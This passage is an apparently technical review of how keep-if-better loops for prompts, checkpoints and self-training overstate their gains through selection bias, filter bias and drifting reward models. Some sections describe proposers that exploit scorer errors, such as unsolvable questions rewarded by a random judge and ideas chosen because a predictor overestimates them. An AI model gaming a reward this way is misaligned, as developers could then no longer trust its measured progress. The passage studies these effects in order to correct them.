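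The shared error cannot change which candidate comes first, since it moves all of them equally. A candidate's lead over the round's average therefore consists of real differences and its own error. The share of the lead that is real, on average, is

h = s² / (s² + e_η²)

which is the shrinkage factor from the Gaussian example of best-of-N. The winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

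overstatement = (1 − h) × √(s² + e_η²) × κ + average of c

where κ is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates. On a fresh selection set the average of c is zero.

Suppose s is 7 points, the variance per item is 0.1, and half of that variance is shared. With 16 items, e_c and e_η are both 5.6 points, h is 0.61, and the overstatement is 3.6 points. With 256 items, the overstatement is 0.3 points.

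These figures average over all winners, including those that the loop rejects. Acceptance selects for error a second time. Take a single candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by e, one standard error of the measured gain. The loop accepts it only if the error exceeds e, which happens about 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is

φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53 standard errors

where φ is the standard normal density and 1 − Φ(1) is the probability of a draw above 1. An accepted candidate of this kind shows an average gain of 0.53e and in fact lowers accuracy by e. If e is 5 points, the loop records a gain of about 2.6 points for a change that costs 5.

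Harmful proposals are common. In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items that the loop did not use in its decisions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

### A threshold for accepting a change

If a developer knows μ, s and the size of both errors, the best rule for a single round estimates each candidate's true effect and adopts the highest if it is positive. Writing gₖ for a candidate's measured gain and ḡ for the round's average, the estimate is

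estimated effect = μ + h × (gₖ − ḡ) + w × (ḡ − μ)

w = s² / (s² + e_η² + K × e_c²)

The estimate starts from the average effect of a proposal, then adds the part of the candidate's lead that is probably real and a fraction of the amount by which the whole round did better than usual. That fraction is small when the shared error is large, because an incumbent that scored low by chance makes the whole round look good.

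Continue the example with 16 items and suppose that the average proposal lowers accuracy by 7 points. Four candidates have measured gains of +6.25, 0, −6.25 and −12.5 points (one item is worth 6.25). Their average is −3.125, and the estimate for the best is

−7 + 0.611 × 9.375 + 0.239 × 3.875 ≈ −0.35

Greedy acceptance would adopt this candidate, while the calibrated rule rejects it. If the best candidate had gained 12.5 points, its estimated effect would be +2.9 and both rules would accept it.

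Without a shared error, the rule reduces to a threshold on the measured gain:

accept if measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

With e at 5.6 points, the threshold is about 4.5 points for 16 items and 0.3 points for 256. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms. A conventional significance test bases its threshold on e alone, without accounting for how good the proposals usually are.

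### What the preregistered runs found

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before their main study began. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. Both models classified questions into the 50 types in TREC. The smaller model also worked on GSM8K and sorted bank customers' messages into the 77 categories in Banking77. Each of these four combinations of model and task had eight random seeds and 600 held-out items. When proposing rewrites, the models saw failed examples from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation.

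The table gives results for greedy acceptance in percentage points, with 16, 64 and 256 selection items:

| Setting | Held-out gain | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

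The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed it on Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

A larger selection set also improved the selected instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the large one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the extra items had no detectable benefit. No rule gained more than 3.1 points there, so better selection could add little.

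Stricter acceptance rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a version of the calibrated rule that took μ and s from earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). A rule that chose the winner on half of the items and required it to win again on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy (standard error 1.2). A significance test at the 5% level almost never accepted anything with 16 items, and on TREC it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain.

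The calibrated rule did better when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh items. The average greedy decision with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better than greedy, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of rounds instead of 44%. Poor calibration may partly explain why the rule did worse in whole runs. Its worst result was on GSM8K (5.7 points below greedy), where μ and s came from a single pilot run. The other likely reason is that whole runs reuse their selection items.

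### How reuse can block later improvements

When a loop reuses its selection set, an incumbent that won by luck keeps its inflated score in every later comparison. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% got 12 of the 16 items right, or 75%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 70% will typically get about 11 right and lose. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It works like a hidden threshold for replacing the incumbent, and it is weaker if the candidates are similar enough to the incumbent to share its luck.

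Their data are consistent with it. In the first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection set, the measured gain of accepted changes with 16 items was too high by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0, though it was off by several points in single settings. For changes accepted later, against an incumbent chosen on the same items, the measured gain was too high by only 5.2 points, although the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. In the second half of the runs, the incumbent's score was about 13.6 points too high with 16 items and 1.7 with 256, relative to the error in the starting instruction's score.

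It is harder to tell whether the hidden threshold makes the loop miss real improvements. In the runs where every candidate had a held-out score, 16% of candidates from round 11 on beat the incumbent on held-out items, while only 1.7% beat it on the selection set. But most of these held-out gains were below 1.8 points, which is within one standard error of zero.

Lock-in also keeps out harmful changes, so drawing fresh items every round is not clearly better. In one TREC setting with 64 items and three seeds, loops that reused the selection set accepted 16 changes, of which 25% were harmful, while loops that drew a new set each round accepted 33, of which 39% were harmful. The held-out gain was 21.3 points with the reused set and 14.4 with fresh sets. This is weak evidence, because the difference in harmful shares was not significant and the fresh-set runs also had fewer valid candidates.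 It does suggest why stricter rules brought no benefit, since greedy acceptance on a reused set may already be strict.

### Validation scores in two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang then examined two existing tools. GEPA rewrites instructions after a language model has reflected on failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it uses throughout the search. They ran it with Qwen3.5-4B on the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B as proposer, and stopped each run after 1,000 scored answers:

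| Task | 16 items, gain reported | 16 items, real gain | 256 items, gain reported | 256 items, real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Using 256 validation items instead of 16 made the reported gain far more accurate but didn't improve the result. A smaller set leaves more of the budget for search, so GEPA made about 40 calls to the proposer with 16 items and only three to five with 256. When the runs continued to 2,250 scored answers, the real gains on TREC were still similar, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256.

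MIPROv2 chooses among a fixed list of proposed instructions, so a smaller evaluation set doesn't give it more proposals to choose from. Using 256 items raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. With 16 items on Banking77, the reported gain was 5.0 points, but the chosen instructions were actually 1.6 points worse than the original.

The overstatement matters most for a system that is already good. When GEPA started from its own best program and used 16 items, its apparent gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but its real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. This doesn't discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

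### Measuring progress on unused items

The simplest remedy leaves the loop alone and checks its result. Near the end of each run, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on items that the loop had never used for selection. The table compares estimates of the total gain over 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and both errors are in percentage points:

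| Estimate | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Own score, each accepted lead shrunk by an estimate of h | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Checking 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop uses on candidates. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average error, but it was still off by up to 8.5 points in individual settings because it cannot correct an error that all candidates share.

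The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so a typical error of 5.7 points is still too large to tell whether a particular run helped. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. Those items must also not be used to make any choices. If a developer runs ten loops and keeps the one that scores best on them, they become another selection set. An audit of the reward itself has to be sized separately, because it must cover the candidates the reward scores.

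### Tests, noisy answers and repeated splits

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) addresses the same bias by replacing greedy acceptance with a betting test. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and uses only the items that either the candidate or the incumbent gets right, but not both. Each win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The loop adopts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20, for example after eight straight wins or after ten wins and one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the average wealth never exceeds 1 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The developer can therefore stop at any time without invalidating the test.

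Shawn compared greedy acceptance with PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 selection items. When no real gain was available and the models' answers varied from run to run, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted fewer than one. On a separate check, 72% to 100% of the greedy changes brought no improvement. Many of them did no harm, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 4.9 points.

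In another experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. PACE made that one change and no others. When the planted gain was only about 18 points, PACE captured 14 points and greedy acceptance captured all 18, so PACE misses some real gains in exchange for safety.

The planted gains make this problem easier than the one in Hu and Tang's runs, where progress came in smaller steps. In their exploratory runs on TREC with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a related betting test accepted nothing with 16 items, so it gained nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the betting test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. Hu and Tang also note that PACE's guarantee covers one fixed candidate on fresh items. It no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same items, or reuses the items in later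 rounds. Even if the guarantee holds for every decision, 20 useless candidates could produce one false acceptance on average.

An acceptance test also judges a change as a whole. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes loops that added a guard against a failure that had never happened. A rule requiring strict improvement rejected the guard when it was proposed alone, but in 2 of 60 runs it got in alongside real fixes and stayed. Requiring a confirmed failure to justify each guard kept it out of all 60 runs and still admitted the fixes.

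The reusable holdout limits what a loop can learn from its evaluation set. It builds on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which studies analyses that depend on the results of earlier ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares a metric's values on the training data and the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training value. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget B.

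The protection comes from differential privacy, which means that replacing any single item barely changes the probabilities of the answers. It is measured by 2B/(σn), where B is the budget of answers, σ is the scale of the noise and n is the number of items. Smaller values mean stronger protection. With noise of five points and a budget of 20 answers, reaching a value of 0.1 takes 8,000 items. With 256 items the value is about 3, a weak guarantee that is of limited use for selection sets as small as those above.

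*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to report the final score. Its method, SIREN, is applied after the search has ended, to a frozen shortlist of configurations and a separate pool of items. It splits the pool in half, uses one half to weight the configurations by their scores, and measures the weighted result on the other half. The estimate is the average over ten such splits, with a confidence interval that accounts for the selection. The interval applies only to the completed search, not to what a second search with the same budget would find.

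In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, the best configuration's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. Only part of this gap is a winner's curse, the bias from choosing and scoring a configuration on the same items. The reference is close to the average of the shortlist because it uses SIREN's weights, which are proportional to the exponential of accuracy. Configurations with accuracies of 35% and 30% therefore get weights that differ by just 5%. When Zhang and colleagues picked the winner on one half of the items and scored it on the other, its score was still 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The winner's curse is probably closer to the difference between the two methods, which is 0.7 to 0.9 points.

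### From instructions to trained models

Hu and Tang tested only instructions, but the formula for the overstatement uses only scores on shared items, so it applies equally to a loop that retrains the model and keeps the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's parameters) if it scores better. The numbers will differ. Successive checkpoints from one training run probably resemble each other more than four separate rewrites do, which would reduce each candidate's own error. If a round of training helps on average, μ is positive and the best threshold in the simple case is below zero, so the loop should sometimes keep a checkpoint that scores slightly worse.

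In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training and ran an untrained copy through the same evaluation. With one answer per problem on 200 mathematics problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between two tests. Most such changes came from the way the server grouped requests, and disappeared when it handled them one at a time. With 128 answers per problem and a tolerance for small changes, the counts dropped to zero learned and one forgotten.

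Even with many samples per problem, a measure that rewards a single correct answer can mistake luck for improvement. On 60 problems from the AIME competition, the untrained model failed to solve 25 in 128 attempts each. In a second test, it solved seven of those 25 at least once, so a common measure of new ability would have credited it with a 28% gain on them without any training. Xu and colleagues pool 11 evaluations of the untrained model and test each problem's change against that baseline. When they applied this test to untrained copies, they found no improvement.

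A real rise in average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training on the model's own verified solutions, as in STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer reliably solve 106 problems it had solved before, compared with a median of eight for the untrained control. A loop that selects checkpoints only by average accuracy would keep this one despite those losses.

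A filter that keeps individual training answers by their reward is subject to that reward's errors, whatever the size of the selection set. A loop that trains on several candidate datasets and keeps the one that gives the best model is making the keep-if-better decision, and randomness in training adds another source of luck. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, three runs of the same majority-vote method changed accuracy on AIME by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Testing the winning checkpoint on unused items can confirm that it is good, but only repeated training runs can show whether the dataset is the reason.

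## Keeping the reward accurate as the proposer changes

A reward that is well calibrated in round one can be poorly calibrated by round five, even if nobody changes the scorer. Calibration also depends on the candidates, which change with each round of training.

A change in difficulty alone can make a calibrated reward inaccurate. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate while the proposer is right half the time, so correct answers are four times as likely as wrong ones to get that score. The loop then moves on to harder prompts, where the proposer is right only 20% of the time. The odds of a correct answer before scoring fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so the odds at a score of 0.8 fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and half of the candidates with that score are now wrong. This may have contributed to R-Zero's decline, since its questions became harder every round.

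Training also removes the errors that the scorer can detect. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct, 50% contain obvious errors that score low, and 10% contain plausible errors that score as high as correct answers. Counting a tie as half right, the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time. If the proposer is then trained to match the high-scoring candidates exactly, 80% of its answers are correct and 20% contain plausible errors. The proposer is twice as accurate, but the scorer now ranks only 50% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. If the scorer also rejects some correct answers at random, plausible errors will gradually replace the correct answers, as the wrong answer that always passed did in the earlier example.

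The proposer may also drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Early studies of training on generated data mostly left out the filter. They found that quality can decline from one generation of models to the next, an effect known as model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter has to be to prevent it. In their theory, a model labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps correct labels at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, and a new classifier trains on the survivors. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if p is below

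p* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and gets every case wrong if p is above it. The condition p < p* is equivalent to p × FPR < (1 − p) × TPR, which means that most survivors are correct. A filter with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a p* of 0.9, so it can cope with labels that are almost 90% wrong.

The jump from perfect to useless occurs because the theory considers a classifier, which gives one label per input. With enough data, the classifier learns the correct label even if only a small majority of its training labels are correct. A language model trained to imitate the candidates that pass the filter also learns to reproduce the incorrect minority. The theory also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent across examples.

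Feng and colleagues then trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Its best guess was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. With 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, but selecting a candidate by the model's own probabilities gave an accurate answer on only 19.2%. New models trained on up to 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while training on answers selected by an exact filter nearly doubled accuracy. Filtering began to help at a p* of about 0.65. They describe this as close to the original model's error rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate near 80%, so the formula is a rough guide here.

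A news-summary experiment shows that a model that writes better summaries is not necessarily better at selecting them. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better ones, selected among them. Training on its selections worked about as well as training on a random selection. When Llama-2 selected its own summaries, the newly trained model improved on the original. An estimate of p* from the generated data predicted this order before any training. But p* depends on both the filter and the generator, so the estimate becomes outdated when the generator changes.

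#### A biased filter over many rounds

Linear regression makes it possible to follow the effect over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, consider outcomes y that equal xᵀθ* plus noise, where x is a list of inputs and θ* the true parameters. The proposer starts as an estimate of θ* from a small amount of real data. In each round it generates outcomes, a filter keeps some of them, and the next estimate uses only the survivors. The filter has its own belief θc about the parameters and keeps an example if

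|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The distance between θc and θ* is the filter's bias. A smaller radius r makes the filter stricter, and σc allows for noise.

Filtering reduces the random error in the estimate but pulls it towards θc. For one direction in parameter space, and in units of the noise variance, the expected squared error is approximately

before: 1/μ²

after one round: m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/μ²

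Here μ² grows with the amount of real data, and n₁ is the number of survivors. The constant m₂ is below 1 and describes how much random error remains. The constants m₁ and m₃ come from the filter's bias and are zero if the filter is unbiased.

Ignoring m₃, suppose m₂ = 0.7, m₁ = 0.05, and there are so many survivors that the first term vanishes. If μ² is 100, one round lowers the error from 0.0100 to 0.0074. If μ² is 1,000, it raises the error from 0.0010 to 0.0030. The filter's bias does not shrink as the proposer improves, so a filter that reduces a large error can increase a small one.

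Over many rounds, Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θc if the number of survivors per round keeps growing. A stricter filter gets it there faster but does not change the destination. In a simplified version with one parameter and no sampling noise, each round multiplies the distance to θc by a constant ρ, which is smaller for a stricter filter. The expected squared error after k rounds is then

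(1 − ρᵏ)² × bias² + ρ²ᵏ × starting variance

With a starting variance of 1, this gives:

| Round | Bias 0.5, lenient filter (ρ = 0.8) | Bias 0.5, strict filter (ρ = 0.5) | Bias 1.5, lenient filter (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

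With a small bias, the error falls to about 0.20 and then rises slightly. The strict filter gives its best result in round 2 and the lenient one in round 7, so training with a stricter filter should also stop earlier. With the large bias, the first two rounds still appear to help, but by round 5 the estimate is worse than at the start, which a developer who tests a biased filter for only two rounds would miss.

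Experiments with neural networks showed early gains followed by a plateau. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a second network rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the strongest rating network had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was gaining information that the rating network already had. With weaker rating networks, the generator plateaued early or got worse.

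#### An exact filter can still select the wrong examples

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) removes the bias by assuming a filter with access to the true value for every input. The filter keeps an example if the generated outcome is within δ of that value. The proposer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its predictions. This noise acts like sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a language model's answers vary.

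Suppose the proposer's prediction for some input is 1 too low, and the filter accepts outcomes within 0.5 of the truth. With a noise level of 3, the filter keeps outcomes where the noise added between 0.5 and 1.5, so the survivors correct the mistake. With a noise level of 0.1, noise that large almost never occurs. The survivors then come from inputs on which the proposer was already accurate, and training on them teaches it little.

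Sheen and Zhou show that strictness helps when δ is small compared with the noise σ. If training updates every parameter and enough examples survive, the error inherited from the proposer shrinks in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴. Halving δ then divides that error by 16 and, when σ is larger than the proposer's typical error, only halves the share of examples that survive. If σ is smaller than both δ and the proposer's typical error, the inherited error hardly changes. Too much noise is also harmful because few examples survive, so a moderate level works best.

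A stricter filter is not always better if training leaves some parameters fixed, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do. Errors in the fixed parameters remain, and they disturb the updated parameters more when fewer candidates pass the filter. Sheen and Zhou also refitted a linear model that predicts human ratings of sentence similarity, using human ratings as the filter's reference. Moderate strictness gave the lowest test error whether they refitted all or half of the parameters. However, noise in the human ratings may partly explain why the strictest filter was not best.

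Together, these analyses suggest why later rounds are harder. Filtering helps only when the proposer's outputs vary by more than the filter's tolerance and its errors are large compared with the filter's bias. Successful training tends to reduce both the variation and the errors. Both analyses assume a single correct set of parameters, which a language model does not have, so their formulas cannot predict when a real loop will start getting worse.

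### Resetting temperature and threshold each round

In B-STaR (2024), Zeng and colleagues adjusted the loop's settings as the proposer changed. They first ran nine rounds of ordinary training on competition mathematics, with 32 candidates per problem. When the filter checked only the final answer, the correct solutions became much less varied. Adding a process reward model largely prevented this.

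To choose settings, they compute a balance score for each prompt:

balance score = min(c/n*, 1) × c/k

where k is the number of survivors, c is the number of different correct solutions among them, and n* is the number of correct solutions the loop wants per prompt. The first factor penalizes having too few correct solutions, and the second penalizes wrong or repeated ones. They set n* to the number of training examples wanted per round divided by the number of prompts, rounded up.

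In the earlier example of 64 candidates, 16 of them correct, suppose the correct ones all differ and n* is 8. Keeping all 64 gives a score of 1 × 16/64 = 0.25, and keeping only two correct ones gives 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. Keeping ten, eight of them correct, gives 1 × 8/10 = 0.8. The cap at 1 stops the loop from raising its average by collecting many solutions to easy prompts.

Each round then has four steps:

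1. The current proposer answers 600 training prompts at several temperatures.
2. The loop applies several reward thresholds to these answers and computes the average balance score for each combination of temperature and threshold.
3. It uses the best combination to generate and filter answers to all the training prompts.
4. It trains the proposer on the survivors for 500 steps.

In the mathematics run, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the fifth, then stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. Low temperatures suited the weak early proposer, when the priority was correct answers, and higher temperatures later kept its answers varied. The threshold changed only once, from 0 to −0.1 after the first round. The average balance score rose from 0.470 to 0.679.

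The table gives the accuracy of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Only the threshold adjusted | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both adjusted | 53.8 | 27.8 |

Zeng and colleagues also searched for the best fixed combination of temperature and threshold, but it did worse than adjusting both. However, adding threshold adjustment to temperature adjustment gained 2.8 points on MATH, which is a lot for a single threshold change of 0.1, so variation between runs may explain some of the gain. With the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage over fixed settings was smaller, at 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

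The balance score is only as accurate as the labels used to compute it. Zeng and colleagues had the correct answer to every training problem, so c was the number of truly correct answers. If a loop without an answer key used the scorer's verdicts instead, a scorer that accepted everything would make every survivor look correct. However, the method needs true labels for only a few hundred prompts, which is much less work than labelling every candidate.

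They did not adjust N, but used as many candidates as their computing budget allowed because more had helped in early trials. Later work on best-of-N gives reasons for caution when the filter relies on a learned reward, because the best N can be small and selection pressure accumulates over rounds. Gui and colleagues choose a limit on N from labelled candidates, and Yano and colleagues estimate one from scores. Both methods assume a fixed proposer, so a loop would have to estimate the limit again as the proposer changes. Sheen and Zhou add that temperature and threshold should be chosen together, since much depends on the ratio between the noise and the filter's tolerance.

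### Freezing the scorer or retraining it

Better settings cannot remove a scorer's bias, so many loops also retrain the scorer. Whether that helps depends on where the new labels come from. In the one-parameter picture, suppose the true value is 0, the proposer starts at 1, the scorer's estimate starts at 0.5, and the proposer moves halfway to the scorer each round. If the scorer is frozen, the proposer converges to 0.5. If the scorer retrains on the candidates it accepted, which lie between the two, it also moves towards the proposer. If both move halfway in the same round, they meet at 0.75, which is further from the truth than the frozen scorer's 0.5.

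Now suppose that outside labels also remove 10% of the scorer's remaining error in each round. Both models then approach the truth, though it takes nine rounds before the proposer does better than it would have with the frozen scorer. (If the proposer and scorer had started with errors in opposite directions, retraining without labels would have cancelled some of the error.)

A frozen scorer also keeps rewards on the same scale. When a loop retrains its scorer, the average reward may rise because the candidates are better or only because the scorer now gives higher scores, and the old threshold may no longer be suitable.

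#### A judge trained on its earlier verdicts

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared a loop with and without training for its scorer in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct plays three roles with shared parameters: it writes questions with answers, solves the questions, and judges the solutions as right or wrong. In each role it can search a copy of Wikipedia. The question writer's reward is the entropy of the judge's verdicts on several solutions to a question, which is highest when half of the solutions pass.

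When the judge was not trained, the loop worked for two cycles. In the third, the question writer began to produce extremely hard or unsolvable questions. The judge's verdicts on these were close to random, and random verdicts have high entropy, so the writer received a high reward for questions the solver could learn nothing from. Accuracy on the test questions stopped improving. The judge's parameters still changed because it shared them with the other two roles, but this did not prevent the failure.

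Training the judge in each cycle greatly reduced the problem, and the loop kept improving for longer before it levelled off. However, the reference labels are the judge's own earlier verdicts on the same solutions. They can make the judge more consistent, which by itself lowers the reward for unsolvable questions, but they cannot show where it was consistently wrong.

The search tool may still have supplied some new information. On a separate set of true answers and wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, the judge became more accurate in each cycle, so it was learning more than how to be consistent. Shared parameters may also have helped, because practice at finding answers can make a model better at checking them.

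Sun and colleagues then added real labels in the third cycle, using a set of questions with known answers that was 1% the size of an existing training set. This made the solver more accurate than the judge's own labels had. They conclude that the judge's ability limits the whole loop, and recommend using generated labels for most of the training and adding real ones late. Given the theory, waiting that long is risky because a biased judge may already have pulled the solver towards its mistakes. They did not test whether the same real labels would have been more useful earlier.

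#### Updates anchored to the reward model's own average

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, retrain a reward model on the proposer's latest answers without any outside labels. They add a second output to the reward model, a value V(x) that estimates the average score of the current proposer's answers to prompt x. An answer's label depends on

a(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x)

where R is the reward model's score. If a is zero or more, the answer counts as good, and training pushes its score further above V. If a is negative, training pushes the score further below. V itself is fitted to the average of the scores. After each update, the new scores train the proposer.

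This keeps the reward model's training data up to date, but the labels only reflect the model's existing scores. Suppose a persuasive wrong answer scores 2, a correct one scores 1, and V is 1.5. The update labels the wrong answer good and the correct one bad, then widens the gap between their scores.

Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks nevertheless rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, with gains on all six. A proposer trained with the improved reward model also had a higher win rate on two tests of open-ended answers, up from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard. These tests use outside judgments, so the reward model did become somewhat better. It likely improved because most of its confident labels were correct and what it learned from them carried over to doubtful cases. That would stop working on prompts where high-scoring errors outnumber correct answers.

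Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that a proposer trained to maximize reward produces the answers on which the reward model is weakest, so under their assumptions the loop finds hard examples automatically. But their objective measures how well the reward model fits its own labels, so the argument does not show that the reward model learns to judge those examples correctly.

The method ignores answers whose scores are too close to V, and the minimum difference it requires shrinks on a fixed schedule. With a starting margin of 0.2, an answer's score must at first differ from V by about 0.4 for the answer to be used. After the first fifth of training, the minimum disappears and any difference produces a label. Unlike B-STaR, the method does not use measurements to adjust its schedule, so the minimum shrinks whether or not the labels have become more reliable.

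Self-evolved reward learning, described at the start, also relies on the scorer's confident labels. It adds no human judgments after the initial set, and the scorer labels answers from an existing dataset, so retraining on them does not by itself adapt the scorer to what the proposer writes later. Its gains show that self-labelling can get more out of a small set of human judgments, but not that the scorer stays accurate as the proposer changes.

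### Predicted rewards checked against real runs

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds measured results back to the scorer during training. The proposer suggests changes to how a language model is built or trained. The true reward is the reduction in that model's error on held-out text, and measuring it requires a full training run. A run takes about 45 hours on one advanced graphics processor for a model of 486 million parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such measurements, or about 1.15 million processor-hours.

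The loop therefore uses a language model to predict the gain. The model's parameters are frozen, but its prompt contains records of real experiments, starting with 100. The loop scales the predictions to make tasks comparable and limits extreme values so that a few huge predictions cannot dominate training.

Lin and colleagues split the proposer's true average gain into two parts:

true gain = predicted gain + (true gain − predicted gain)

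Training uses only the first part. It can raise the predicted gain by finding better ideas or ideas whose gains the predictor overestimates, and in the second case the term in brackets falls by as much as the prediction rises. To limit this, the loop periodically runs the current proposals with the highest predictions and adds the measured gains to the predictor's records. This concentrates measurements where selection is most likely to have found an overestimate.

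According to Lin and colleagues, a predictor with fixed records eventually ranked proposals worse than random. When results were added to its records, it overestimated proposals less and largely kept its ability to rank them.

They tested the trained proposer with real runs on tasks that it had not seen. Gains for autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, are in thousandths of a bit per byte. Gains for diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps, are in hundredths of a nat per token:

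| Proposer | Average gain, autoregressive | Harmful proposals | Average gain, diffusion | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same, shown 300 real records | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the records with positive gains | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 | 52.8% |
| GPT-6-sol, shown 300 real records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0% |
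| Trained on predicted gains with periodic checks | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

The trained proposer had the largest average gain for both kinds of model, and collecting its data cost 33% less than collecting the 300 records. Simply imitating the successful real experiments did not help, even though those examples were correct. A change that improves one model can harm another, and a few hundred successes may be too few to learn which change suits which model. The trained proposer still made harmful suggestions more often than GPT-6-sol did with the records, so its higher average gain comes from larger improvements when its suggestions help.

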